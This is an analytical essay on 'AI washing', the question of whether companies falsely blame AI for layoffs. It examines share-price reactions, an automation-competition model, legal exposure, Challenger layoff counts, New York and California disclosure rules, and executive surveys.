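0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 percent

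Investors in this example are thoroughly sceptical, and the AI explanation doesn't raise any company's share price. But shares in each of the 80 dishonest companies fall by 3 percent, instead of the 5 percent they would fall if the company told the truth. This hurts the 20 honest companies, whose shares fall when they should have risen.

Honest companies therefore have a reason to prove what they say. Schloetzer suggests that a chief executive who eliminates 500 positions could attribute about 150 of the cuts to automation of particular back-office work, and the other 350 to market conditions and a change of strategy. This would be much more informative than most announcements. But a dishonest company could easily invent such figures, so investors would also need records of the work the software had taken over.

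The incentive argument also doesn't explain why companies often give less flattering reasons for layoffs than AI. Employers attributed 245,000 US job cuts to market and economic conditions in the first 11 months of 2025, more than four times as many as they attributed to AI, according to the figures Lichtenberg reports. Many of them probably couldn't plausibly blame AI, and others may not have needed to. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, and its finance chief said the aim was to remove layers and let engineers do their work. ASML already profits from the AI boom, so it had little to gain by advertising its own use of AI.

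So the argument explains why some companies would want to blame AI falsely, but it can't show that any particular company did, because a company that had truly replaced its staff with AI would have the same reason to tell investors.

### What happens to share prices

Blaming AI for layoffs may not please investors. They used to reward layoffs that were part of a strategic restructuring and punish those caused by falling sales or rising costs, according to Fortune (2025). But when Goldman Sachs analysts examined recent layoff announcements in December 2025, they found that shares fell by an average of 2 percent even when companies gave harmless reasons such as automation.

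CNBC tracked 23 companies in the S&P 500 that had explicitly tied layoffs to AI. On 15 May 2026, shares in 13 of them (56 percent) were below their price on the day of the announcement, by about 25 percent on average. Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) concludes that the reaction to such layoffs has "flipped". TechNews' Taiwanese report on the same figures is titled *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026), or "Has cutting costs with AI become box-office poison?"

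The figures can't support either conclusion. If every share had an even chance of being up or down, 13 or more out of 23 would be down about a third of the time. The 25 percent also leaves out the other ten companies. If their shares rose by 32.5 percent on average, the whole group broke even:

13 × 25 ÷ 10 = 32.5

Market Briefs compares each company's share price with its own earlier price, over periods of months to most of a year, and not with the share prices of similar companies that made no such cuts. The stock market as a whole was reaching record highs, which makes the falls look worse, but many of them had other causes. Nike's shares fell about 35 percent after it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs in January and cited automation. A cut that small is very unlikely to explain the loss of a third of Nike's value, and Market Briefs mentions tariffs and the Iran war as pressures on these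 companies. Salesforce's shares fell about 32 percent, but its investors, like Atlassian's, were worried that AI would damage software companies in general.

An event study avoids some of these problems by looking only at the days around an announcement and subtracting the return that investors would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Ma and his colleagues come closest to this. They measured the stock market's reaction to AI layoff announcements and found an average return close to zero. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of cases, although some shares jumped, as Block's did. Ma doesn't say in his article how many days they measured or how they adjusted for the rest of the market. Many companies also announce layoffs along with their quarterly results, which makes it hard to separate the market's reactions to the two.

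Even a reliable average of zero wouldn't refute the incentive argument. A company that has already decided to cut jobs has an incentive to blame AI if that explanation would be received better than the real one. If admitting to weak demand would cost it 6 percent and blaming AI would cost it 2 percent, it is better off blaming AI. Comparing companies that gave different reasons doesn't show whether blaming AI helps, because those that admit to weak demand usually do have weak demand. A better test would compare companies that blamed AI with companies that didn't but had similar sales, profits and past hiring.

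Managers may also be wrong about what investors want. Cappelli's claim is about what managers think investors want to hear, and they may keep blaming AI for some time after investors have stopped welcoming that explanation.

### The argument that competition makes the cuts real

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) give a very different account, in which companies really do replace workers with AI, and replace too many. In their mathematical model, identical companies compete in one market, and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate. A company saves money on every job it automates, but each further job is harder to automate than the last. The dismissed workers have less to spend, which reduces sales for all the companies.

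The trap arises because each company keeps all of its own savings but bears only a fraction of the lost sales. Suppose seven companies pay $100 for each job and AI can do it for $30, so automating a job saves $70. The dismissed worker recovers 30 percent of the lost wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on this market's products. Sales therefore fall by $35, but the company that dismissed the worker loses only a seventh of that:

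$70 − $35 ÷ 7 = $65

Before the cost of fitting AI into the business, automating the job is worth $65 to the company but only $35 to the seven companies together. If that cost rises steadily from nothing for the first job to $100 for the last, each company automates 65 percent of its jobs, although they would all earn the most if they all stopped at 35 percent. Automating 65 percent raises profit per original job by only about $1.60 compared with no automation, while automating 35 percent would raise it by about $6.10.

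Companies can't solve this by talking to one another, because each does better by automating 65 percent whatever its rivals do. More competition makes the problem worse because each company bears a smaller share of the lost sales. A monopolist would bear all of them and stop at 35 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income or a tax on profits wouldn't change the companies' choice. Retraining would narrow the gap, but only a tax on each automated job, $30 in this example, would close it. If dismissed workers move to better-paid jobs, each company instead automates too little, because the workers' extra spending benefits every company.

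The model shows how competition could lead sensible managers to make cuts that hurt their own industry, but not that managers are doing so. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI can do the work more cheaply, which sceptics dispute, and they use Block as an example by taking Dorsey's explanation at face value. Their numbers also work only if the "market" is a large part of the economy, since former Block employees, for example, don't spend half their income on payment services. The model leaves out investors, so it can't show whether companies exaggerate AI's role to impress them.

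There is another reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from share prices. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School, whom Market Briefs quotes, points out that if every company cuts costs with AI, none of them ends up ahead. Investors who expect this have no reason to bid up the shares of a company that has truly replaced its staff with AI. A flat share price may therefore mean that investors don't believe the company, or that they believe it and expect its rivals to do the same.

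Comparing listed and private companies could help to tell the two explanations apart. If listed companies blame AI mainly to please shareholders, they should do so more often than private companies of similar size in the same industry. If competition is forcing companies to automate, both groups should be cutting the same kinds of jobs.

### Legal risks

David Shargel, a lawyer at Bracewell, warned in March that companies can face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators think they have misled investors (Bracewell, 2026). The main US rule, the SEC's Rule 10b-5, prohibits false or misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. To win a case under it, the SEC or a private investor must also show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so a chief executive who sincerely overestimated AI would not normally have broken the rule.

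The wording of an announcement affects the company's legal risk. "AI now answers 60 percent of our customers' questions" is a claim about the present, which the company's own records could disprove. "We expect AI to cover this work" is a forecast, and a 1995 law protects many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Cappelli noticed that companies tend to use forecasts, but they may be doing so on their lawyers' advice.

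Unlike the SEC, private investors must prove that the false statement caused them a loss. This will be difficult if AI explanations barely move share prices, as Ma found on average. Investors would have a better case against a company whose shares jumped when it blamed AI and fell when the real reason came out.

The SEC's cases against Delphia and Global Predictions were about what the firms told clients about their services, not layoffs. In a case about layoffs, the SEC would have to show what managers believed when they planned the cuts. It can demand emails and staffing plans, which journalists and academics rarely see, so an investigation might produce better evidence of AI washing than anything now public.

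Dismissed employees usually have a weaker claim. In most US states an employer can dismiss people without a good reason, so giving a false reason is not generally illegal in itself. But a false reason can help an employee who sues for discrimination, because a court may treat it as evidence that the employer was hiding an unlawful motive. A 60-year-old whose employer blamed AI would have a stronger case if a 30-year-old soon took over the same work.

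### The cost of losing employees' trust

Employees are harder to fool than investors. Shargel points out that they tend to know how much AI their employer uses, and they may lose trust in a company that says AI has replaced people if they have not seen it affect their own work.

Employees may react badly to the AI explanation even if it is true. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers, and found that comments about AI became sharply more negative after companies announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt better about AI also tended to be more productive. Managers were consistently optimistic about AI on about 10,000 earnings calls, but their tone had no significant relationship with productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs are self-defeating, because frightened employees resist the tools that were supposed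 to make them more efficient. TechNews cites a similar Gartner finding that layoffs do not improve the return on AI investment.

Ma may have cause and effect partly reversed, since employees at a struggling company are likely to be gloomy about AI and much else. But his finding about managers is a good reason to give little weight to cheerful statements about AI on earnings calls.

Glassdoor found that the positive share of its reviews mentioning AI fell from 81 percent in 2019 to 43 percent in 2026, according to HCAMag's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in who was writing, since few people outside technology companies had much reason to mention AI in 2019, and mentions rose by 240 percent in the latest year alone. A survey by the consultancy Mercer, which Quartz cites, found that 40 percent of employees were concerned about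 losing their jobs to AI in 2026, up from 28 percent in 2024. Neither source shows how many employees think their employer lied about a layoff. An angry review could come from someone who believes the AI explanation and fears for their own job, or from someone who doesn't believe it and no longer trusts management.

This matters more if the company later needs people back. Forrester says 55 percent of employers regret cutting jobs for AI (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). Their regret suggests that many of them had believed in the technology, since a company that used AI only as an excuse would have had no reason to be disappointed by it.

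Employees' reviews could also help test companies' claims that AI caused layoffs. Researchers could check whether staff at a company that blamed AI had mentioned using it in the months before the layoffs, and in which departments. If the customer support team had been complaining for a year about a chatbot taking over its work, the company's explanation would be easier to believe.

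## Counts of the reasons employers give

Companies have reasons to blame AI for layoffs and reasons not to mention it, and both affect any count based on what they say. The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, whose main business is helping dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since May 2023, according to *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026), a paper about measuring prosperity.

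### How Challenger sorts the cuts

CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, says the count is based on layoff data from state labour departments. Challenger must also use companies' public statements, because it included Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030, and state notices don't cover cuts that far ahead. CME Group advises caution because Challenger combines cuts due next month with cuts due in several years and doesn't separate dismissals from jobs left unfilled when people leave. The count also misses jobs that a company eliminates in small batches over a long period, and it isn't seasonally adjusted.

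Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) divides the 1,206,374 job cuts of 2025 among 28 reasons. The 28 figures add up to the total, so each job is counted under only one reason. When a company gives several reasons, someone has to pick one or divide the jobs between them. Atlassian, for example, said it was cutting jobs to invest in AI, expand its sales team and strengthen its finances.

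Many of the reasons describe what a company did but not why. Closings accounted for 191,480 cuts in 2025, restructuring for 133,611 and cost-cutting for 81,392, together a third of the total. If a company closed a support department because a chatbot was answering the calls, the cuts could easily be counted under "closing". Challenger also has a separate heading, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", with 20,219 cuts. Adding these to the 54,836 cuts attributed to AI would raise AI's share for 2025 from 4.5 to 6.2 percent.

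Sceptics usually suggest overhiring as the real cause of AI-cited cuts, but it isn't one of the 28 reasons Challenger counts. Yet Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, blamed the technology industry's layoffs on AI "coupled with over-hiring over the last decade". Offshoring rarely appears in the counts either. Challenger attributed 20 job cuts in 2025 to international relocation and 272 to outsourcing work to another US company. The true numbers are almost certainly much higher, but few employers volunteer that they are sending jobs abroad.

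Even Challenger sometimes treats stated reasons as causes. Its December report says AI "has been responsible for" 54,836 announced layoff plans, but Challenger knows only that employers named AI. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) is more careful, noting that the causes behind the figures are unverified and that announced cuts don't always become job losses.

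### The rise since 2023

Employers cited AI for 4,247 job cuts in 2023, 12,742 in 2024 and 54,836 in 2025. In the first eleven months of 2026 they cited it for 142,393, or 21 percent of the 692,510 cuts they announced. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for November 2025 lists 54,694 for the same months of 2025, so the 2026 figure is 160 percent higher.

The monthly figures are far more erratic. The table uses Challenger's own reports and its figures as reported by CME Group, Human Resources Director and Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*.

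| Month | All announced cuts | AI-cited cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 153,074 | 31,039 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 71,321 | 6,280 | 9% |
| December 2025 | 35,553 | 142 | 0.4% |
| January 2026 | about 108,400 | about 7,600 | 7% |
| March 2026 | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

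Revell (2026) reports in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* that AI was the most common stated reason for cuts in May. Employers then cited it far less, for fewer than 8,700 cuts in total from August to October, before citing it more again in November. These swings mostly reflect which large employers happened to be announcing layoffs, since the technology did not get worse over the summer and then recover.

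AI-cited cuts in November were a little more than triple those of November 2025 and over 16 times October's. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN put the larger increase in its headline, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which says that AI layoffs surged 16-fold as restructuring reached companies outside technology. But October was unusually quiet. Bramwell (2026), in *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years*, reports that employers announced the fewest cuts for any October since 2023. The comparison with November 2025 avoids that problem and most of the seasonal one.

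The second half of the CFi.CN headline describes the change Andy Challenger pointed to when he said, "What is different is who is citing it." Earlier in the year it was mostly technology companies that blamed AI, but in November consumer goods makers and insurers did too. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, more than in any other month on record, including November 2008, during the financial crisis. Allstate was one of the insurers that named AI as a factor. The count is good evidence of this change because it records the reasons employers give.

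### Why AI's share rose to 21 percent

AI's share of announced cuts was 4.7 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 and 20.6 percent in the same months of 2026. Part of this rise came from the smaller total. All announced cuts fell by 41 percent, from 1,170,821 to 692,510. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI-cited cuts would have made up a much smaller share:

142,393 ÷ 692,510 = 20.6 percent

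142,393 ÷ 1,170,821 = 12.2 percent

Employers cited AI for 2.6 times as many cuts as a year earlier. Total cuts fell over the same period, which multiplied AI's share by a further 1.7 and made it about 4.4 times as large. The rise in share from 5 percent to 21 percent therefore overstates the growth in the number of cuts employers blamed on AI.

The total fell largely because the federal government cut fewer jobs. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, was the leading reason for announced cuts, with 293,753. Government cuts of all kinds fell 92 percent in 2026, to 23,794, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. That drop accounts for about 60 percent of the fall in the total.

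Leaving government out gives a fairer comparison, since no one was suggesting that AI had replaced civil servants on the scale of the DOGE cuts. Outside government, employers announced about 863,000 cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and 669,000 in the same months of 2026. If no government employers cited AI for their cuts, AI's share of the remaining cuts rose from 6.3 to 21.3 percent. So the DOGE cuts lowered AI's overall share in 2025, but the share still more than tripled when government is excluded.

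These counts don't show that AI caused more layoffs, because employers could have started blaming AI for more of the cuts they would have made anyway. Outside government, AI-cited cuts rose by about 88,000 while cuts for other reasons fell by about 282,000, so relabelling could account for the whole increase.

The technology industry's figures are a hint that some relabelling took place. Its announced cuts for all reasons rose by only about 25,000, from 153,536 to 178,450. If technology companies made even half of the 88,000 additional AI-cited cuts, then the industry's cuts for other reasons fell by at least 19,000. AI washing would produce this pattern, but so would companies that finished correcting their pandemic overhiring by the end of 2025 and then began a new set of cuts because of AI. Someone would have to go through the announcements company by company to tell which happened.

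### How one announcement can change a month

Procter & Gamble's plan to cut 20 to 30 percent of its product-supply jobs by 2030 probably explains much of November's jump. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most since at least 2012, after averaging about 3,400 a month from January to October. The increase of about 13,400 is close to the 13,000 jobs P&G would cut at the middle of its range, which is 25 percent of 52,000.

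If Challenger entered 13,000 jobs for P&G and listed them all under AI, the rest of November looks quite different:

(20,992 − 13,000) ÷ (75,321 − 13,000) = 13 percent

P&G's plan alone would then have raised AI's share for the month from 13 to 28 percent. P&G has four years to carry out the plan, an average of about 270 jobs a month. But the count puts all the jobs in November 2026 and will not include them again when P&G eliminates them.

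Many of the jobs may not be in the United States, since P&G's supply workforce is spread across 35 countries. Challenger assigns cuts to the place of the layoff or to the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement, and it seems to have counted P&G's whole worldwide plan in Ohio, where the company is based. Ohio led all states in November with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

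Block had a similar effect in February 2026. Employers cited AI for 27,645 cuts in the first quarter, and subtracting the January and March figures leaves about 4,700 for February. Block's roughly 4,200 cuts would be about nine tenths of those, so the accuracy of February's AI count depends almost entirely on whether Jack Dorsey's explanation was true.

The classification of one employer's layoffs can greatly change the count of AI-cited cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) lists 31,039 such cuts for the month in which Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs. Amazon's own statements left AI's part in those layoffs unclear, so Challenger could reasonably have included or excluded them. If it included all 14,000, they made up 45 percent of that month's AI-cited cuts and a quarter of those for the whole year. If it excluded them, other employers blamed AI for all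 31,039 cuts rather than about 17,000.

For these reasons a year's total is more useful than a month's, though a few announcements can still distort it. More than half of the AI-cited cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 came in March, May and November.

### AI-cited cuts among all US layoffs

Most layoffs never reach Challenger's count. In recent years the official survey of job turnover by the Bureau of Labor Statistics has usually recorded about 1.7 million layoffs and discharges a month, a figure that includes small firms and people dismissed individually. Over eleven months that comes to almost 19 million:

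142,393 ÷ 18,700,000 = 0.8 percent

The comparison is rough, because some of the AI-cited cuts won't happen until later years and others may never happen. But no reasonable adjustment would bring the result close to 21 percent. That figure is a share of announced cuts, and all 692,510 announced cuts are equivalent to less than 4 percent of total layoffs and discharges.

AI may cause more than 0.8 percent of layoffs, because Challenger misses those that employers don't announce, such as when a small accounting firm lets two bookkeepers go because software now does their work. The 21 percent can't be applied to all 19 million, because the large companies that publish their reasons differ from restaurants and building firms, which dismiss many people for reasons unrelated to AI.

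Even if every layoff attributed to AI had another cause, AI washing would have affected the stated reason for fewer than one in a hundred layoffs in the national figures.

### Goldman Sachs's higher count

Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023 is 214,218, but that runs through November. The two seem to differ by about one month's layoffs, until the extra month comes off:

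214,218 − 20,992 = 193,226

Over the same period, Goldman's figure is almost 15,000 higher than Challenger's, or about 8 percent. Goldman may have included some of Challenger's "Technological Update (possibly AI)" cuts. Adding all of them would take the total above Goldman's, to more than 213,000, because there were 20,219 in 2025 alone. Goldman may instead have counted different announcements or treated companies that gave several reasons differently.

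The two counts differ by 8 percent, a small gap given how hard the reasons are to classify. But their rough agreement isn't evidence that AI caused the cuts, because both rely on what companies said and would include any cuts falsely blamed on AI.

### New York's checkbox

Employers give completely different answers on an official New York form that asks about automation. US law requires larger employers to give advance notice of a mass layoff, called a WARN notice after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. New York, like some other states, has its own version of the law. In January 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul announced that New York would ask employers to disclose in these notices whether AI had played a part in the layoffs. The aim was to give the state's labour department data on how technology affects workers, according to Clark and Foreman in *Governor Hochul Seeks to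 Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*.

The form now has a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review. By February 2026, after almost a year, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 employees. None had ticked the box, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, December 2026) reports the same result for the full first year.

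Employers nationally cited AI for 4.5 percent of the cuts they announced in 2025. At that rate, about 1,300 of the 28,300 New Yorkers would have worked for employers that ticked the box. The National Law Review gives two possible explanations: AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and employers did not report it. The first would make companies that blame AI in public much more suspect, and the second would mean they are hiding displacement from the state.

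HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) lists Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley among the employers that left the box blank. The article contrasts this with the fact that all three had discussed adopting AI, but the two are compatible, since a bank can use AI widely and still lay people off because trading is slow. Amazon's blank box is also consistent with Jassy's denial that AI was behind its October cuts. It would be much stronger evidence of AI washing if a company had told investors that AI was replacing its staff and then left the box blank, and none of these three had clearly done so.

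Employers also have good reasons to leave the box blank even if AI did contribute. Ticking it invites questions from reporters, unions and legislators and brings no obvious benefit. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified this reluctance as an obstacle in the week Hochul announced the plan. The wording also makes a blank easy to justify. A company that cuts staff to pay for data centres, or because it expects AI to do their work next year, can reasonably say that no automation has contributed yet, and it would struggle to name the technology.

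Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is guidance on what counts and whether the question is mandatory.

The result is also becoming outdated, because employers have made more than 90 percent of 2026's AI-cited cuts since the end of February, around the time the form's first year ended. If the box is still blank after a year in which employers nationally blamed AI for a fifth of their announced cuts, that will be harder to attribute to chance or the state of the technology, though lawyers' advice could still explain it.

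### Laws that would require more disclosure

Other states are adopting similar rules. California's matters most, because the state accounts for 20 percent of cuts announced in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951 on 30 September. From July 2027, employers there must say in their notices if AI or other automated technology caused a mass layoff. The law does not change the penalties or the size of layoff covered, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The state must also publish a quarterly summary of the jobs lost to technology, Giella reports.

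California's "caused" is narrower than New York's "contributed to". An employer that thinks it would have made 700 of 1,000 cuts anyway could honestly tick New York's box, but might decide for California that AI had not caused the layoff as a whole. Connecticut's law, which took effect in October, has a looser test because a reduction need only be connected to AI or another technological change.

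New York's legislature has also passed the AI Labor Information Act, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year on how AI was affecting their hiring and business practices, whether or not they laid anyone off. The reports could reveal jobs that companies stop filling, which neither Challenger nor a WARN notice would pick up. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reports that legislators passed the bill in June 2026 and were still urging Hochul to act on it in early September.

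Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect reports of layoffs linked to AI from businesses and federal agencies and publish the results, according to Giella. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a version in the House of Representatives in June 2026. The bill was still before Congress in early December.

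A national reporting rule would produce more complete figures than Challenger can, since it would not depend on press releases. But employers would still decide which layoffs count as AI-related, so the figures could still reflect only the reasons employers give, in official filings instead of public statements. The rule would help more if employers also had to report which system did the work, when they installed it and how much of the work it had taken over, because an inspector could check those facts.

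### Errors in both directions

A sceptic might treat the 142,393 AI-cited cuts as the most that AI could have caused, on the grounds that some of them are AI washing. But employers may also have cut jobs because of AI and given another reason. The number of announced cuts that AI really caused depends on both errors:

AI-caused cuts = p × 142,393 + q × 550,117

Here p is the share of AI-cited cuts that AI caused, and q is the share of all other announced cuts that AI caused without the employer saying so. Suppose p is 30 percent, so that most AI-cited cuts are washing in Altman's sense. AI then caused about 43,000 cuts if q is zero and about 153,000 if q is 20 percent. The second figure is higher than the number of cuts employers attributed to AI, even though 70 percent of those attributions would be false.

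These values are invented, and 20 percent may well be too high, but the count doesn't estimate p or q. A rise in AI-cited cuts could mean that AI was causing more layoffs, that more companies were using it as an excuse, or that companies had become more willing to admit to layoffs AI was already causing.

California's new notices could at least help catch individual companies that misstate AI's role in their layoffs. Once the notices begin in July 2027, anyone could compare what employers that blamed AI for layoffs told investors with what they told the state about the same jobs. A company might tell investors that AI made 500 people unnecessary but leave AI out of its notice. The mismatch wouldn't show which statement was wrong, but it would give regulators a good reason to ask for the company's staffing plans.

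## What executives and managers say in surveys

Challenger can count only the reasons employers give in public. In surveys, researchers can ask executives privately whether AI was already doing the work or the company only hoped it would. The two most quoted results seem to contradict each other. In one survey, about 90 percent of executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies, while in another, 60 percent said they had cut staff in anticipation of AI.

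### The survey behind the 90 percent

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The National Bureau of Economic Research published the paper in February 2026, and the researchers revised it in March. They asked executives how adopting AI had affected "the number of employees in your business over the past three years", and offered five answers, from a rise of more than 5 percent to a fall of more than 5 percent. More than 90 percent reported no effect.

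They asked separately about productivity, measured as sales per employee, and 89 percent reported no effect on that. Reporters often confuse the two results. Rogelberg gives "nearly 90%" for employment, which is closer to the productivity figure, and IT Pro merges them into a single finding about "employment or productivity". The first version of the study, by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026), added to the confusion, because its summary said that over 80 percent of firms saw no impact on either. That is consistent with the later figures. If the firms that saw an effect on employment were not the ones that saw an effect on productivity, the share that saw neither could be as low as 79 percent:

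90 + 89 − 100 = 79

| Country | No effect on employment so far | Average effect on employment so far | No effect on productivity so far | Expected effect on productivity, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | 91% | +2.3% |
| Britain | 89% | −0.14% | 89% | +1.9% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | 91% | +0.9% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | 79% | +0.9% |
| All four | over 90% | about zero | 89% | +1.4% |

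An average effect of −0.09 percent sounds like nothing, but US private employers have about 135 million employees:

0.09 percent × 135 million = about 120,000 jobs

Employers cited AI for 71,825 job cuts from May 2023 to the end of 2025, so nine in ten executives could truthfully report no effect even if AI really caused every one of those cuts. The 120,000 estimate is very rough, because the researchers had to assume that a "small" effect meant 2.5 percent and a "large" one 7.5 percent. It is also net of any jobs that AI created.

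This is the best of the surveys. Central banks sponsored three of the four national panels. In the United States, the Atlanta Fed recruits executives by telephone, checks who they are and pays them nothing. The researchers gave larger employers more weight everywhere except Australia, so many tiny firms with no use for AI can't explain the result. They also show that sales and employment in the US and British panels have risen and fallen with the official figures for about a decade. But they first adjusted the panel data to match the average and spread of the official data, so the comparison tests only whether the timing of the changes matches.

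The same executives expected AI to have a larger effect over the next three years. They predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The expected fall in employment was 1.2 percent in the United States and 1.4 percent in Britain. These predictions fit Altman's view that the real effect on jobs was still to come, though 63 percent of firms expected no effect on employment over those three years. US employees who answered the same questions thought AI would increase employment at their companies by 0.5 percent.

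British firms that expected their workforce to shrink predicted that about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. If they are right, most of the jobs lost to AI there won't appear in layoff announcements.

### The survey behind the 60 percent

The 60 percent comes from a survey of 1,006 top executives in 11 countries and 32 industries. Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan published it in March 2026 through the Return on AI Institute, which Srinivasan runs. Rumage reports that another 29 percent were hiring fewer people than normal, and that 2 percent had made large reductions because of AI they had actually put to use.

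The "thirty times" in the Return on AI Institute's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026), comes from dividing 60 percent by 2 percent, but the two figures cover different things. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the underlying report as referring to "actual or planned headcount reductions" in anticipation of AI, so the 60 percent seems to include companies that had not yet cut anyone. The 60 percent also covers cuts of any size, while the 2 percent covers only large ones, so a company that had replaced a few support staff with a working chatbot would not be in the 2 percent.

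The three figures add up to 91 percent, which suggests that each executive chose one answer. If so, at most 9 percent can have made smaller cuts because of AI already in use, and the ratio could be much lower than thirty:

60 ÷ (2 + 9) = 5.5

Anticipatory layoffs would still be far more common than cuts based on working AI, but the gap would be less spectacular.

HRTech Cube's *Study* reports that nearly 90 percent of organisations in the survey had "reduced or frozen hiring" in anticipation of AI. This figure appears to be the sum of the 60 percent and the 29 percent. HRD reports the 90 percent and then "another 60%" that cut staff, which would count most companies twice.

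The institute's sponsor, Scaled Agile, promotes its own "AI-Native" model for reorganising companies around AI, according to ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet*. A finding that companies cut jobs before measuring what AI does for them is useful to a firm that offers to help them reorganise. The finding may still be true, but the survey deserves less weight than one run by a central bank.

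### Why both results can be true

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees lays off 20 support staff because it expects AI to answer more queries next year, and hires 20 engineers to build the system. Its chief executive could tell Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected its headcount, and tell Davenport and Srinivasan that it had cut staff in anticipation of AI. Both answers would be accurate, because the first question is about total headcount and the second is about cuts.

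The word "adoption" also matters, because an executive who has laid off people to prepare for software that hasn't arrived may reasonably say that adopting AI has had no effect so far.

The surveys also covered different kinds of companies. Yotzov and colleagues tried to represent whole economies, and 69 percent of their firms used some form of AI. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 90 percent of organisations said they were already getting value from AI. Companies that have invested heavily in AI are more likely to plan their staffing around it.

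Other surveys of particular groups also produce high figures. Chief Executive, a business magazine, found that 31 percent of companies in its benchmarking survey had already reduced headcount because of AI. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80 percent reported workforce reductions, according to OODA Loop's *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*. Angelo (2026) reports that these reductions were not correlated with higher returns on the technology. If companies cut jobs whether or not AI was paying off, savings already achieved with AI probably did not lead to most of the cuts. The companies may have cut jobs because they expected AI to pay off later, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

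These differences explain how both results can be accurate, but the 60 percent figure is probably far too high for companies in general. When Federal Reserve researchers surveyed US finance chiefs in early 2026, very few expected to lay anyone off for any reason.

### What finance chiefs say

Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta regularly survey chief financial officers (CFOs), who usually know what a job cut is meant to save. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers that 734 finance executives gave to this survey and a supplementary one near the end of 2025.

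Executives answered in their own words when asked which roles and responsibilities AI would replace. Half said none, 6 percent were unsure, and 44 percent described some degree of replacement. Replacement did not necessarily mean layoffs, since a company can hand a responsibility such as data entry to AI and keep the person who did it. Executives at companies with 500 or more employees said AI had barely changed their headcount in 2025 but expected it to reduce headcount by 0.7 percent in 2026. Those at smaller companies expected a slight increase. S&P Global found a similar shift towards AI-related job losses among large enterprises in a November 2025 survey.

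Small firms' budgets help explain the difference. The median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions and services, an amount unlikely to replace many people. The median large firm planned to spend $300,000.

Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply that AI would reduce US employment by about 502,000 jobs in 2026, or just under 0.4 percent. The margin of error runs from 262,000 to 741,000. Even the lower figure is well above the 142,393 job cuts for which employers cited AI in the first eleven months of the year. The survey figure is a forecast and includes jobs that companies don't fill, so the two aren't directly comparable. But if the finance chiefs were roughly right, AI reduced employment in 2026 by more jobs than employers publicly blamed on it, even if many of the public claims were false.

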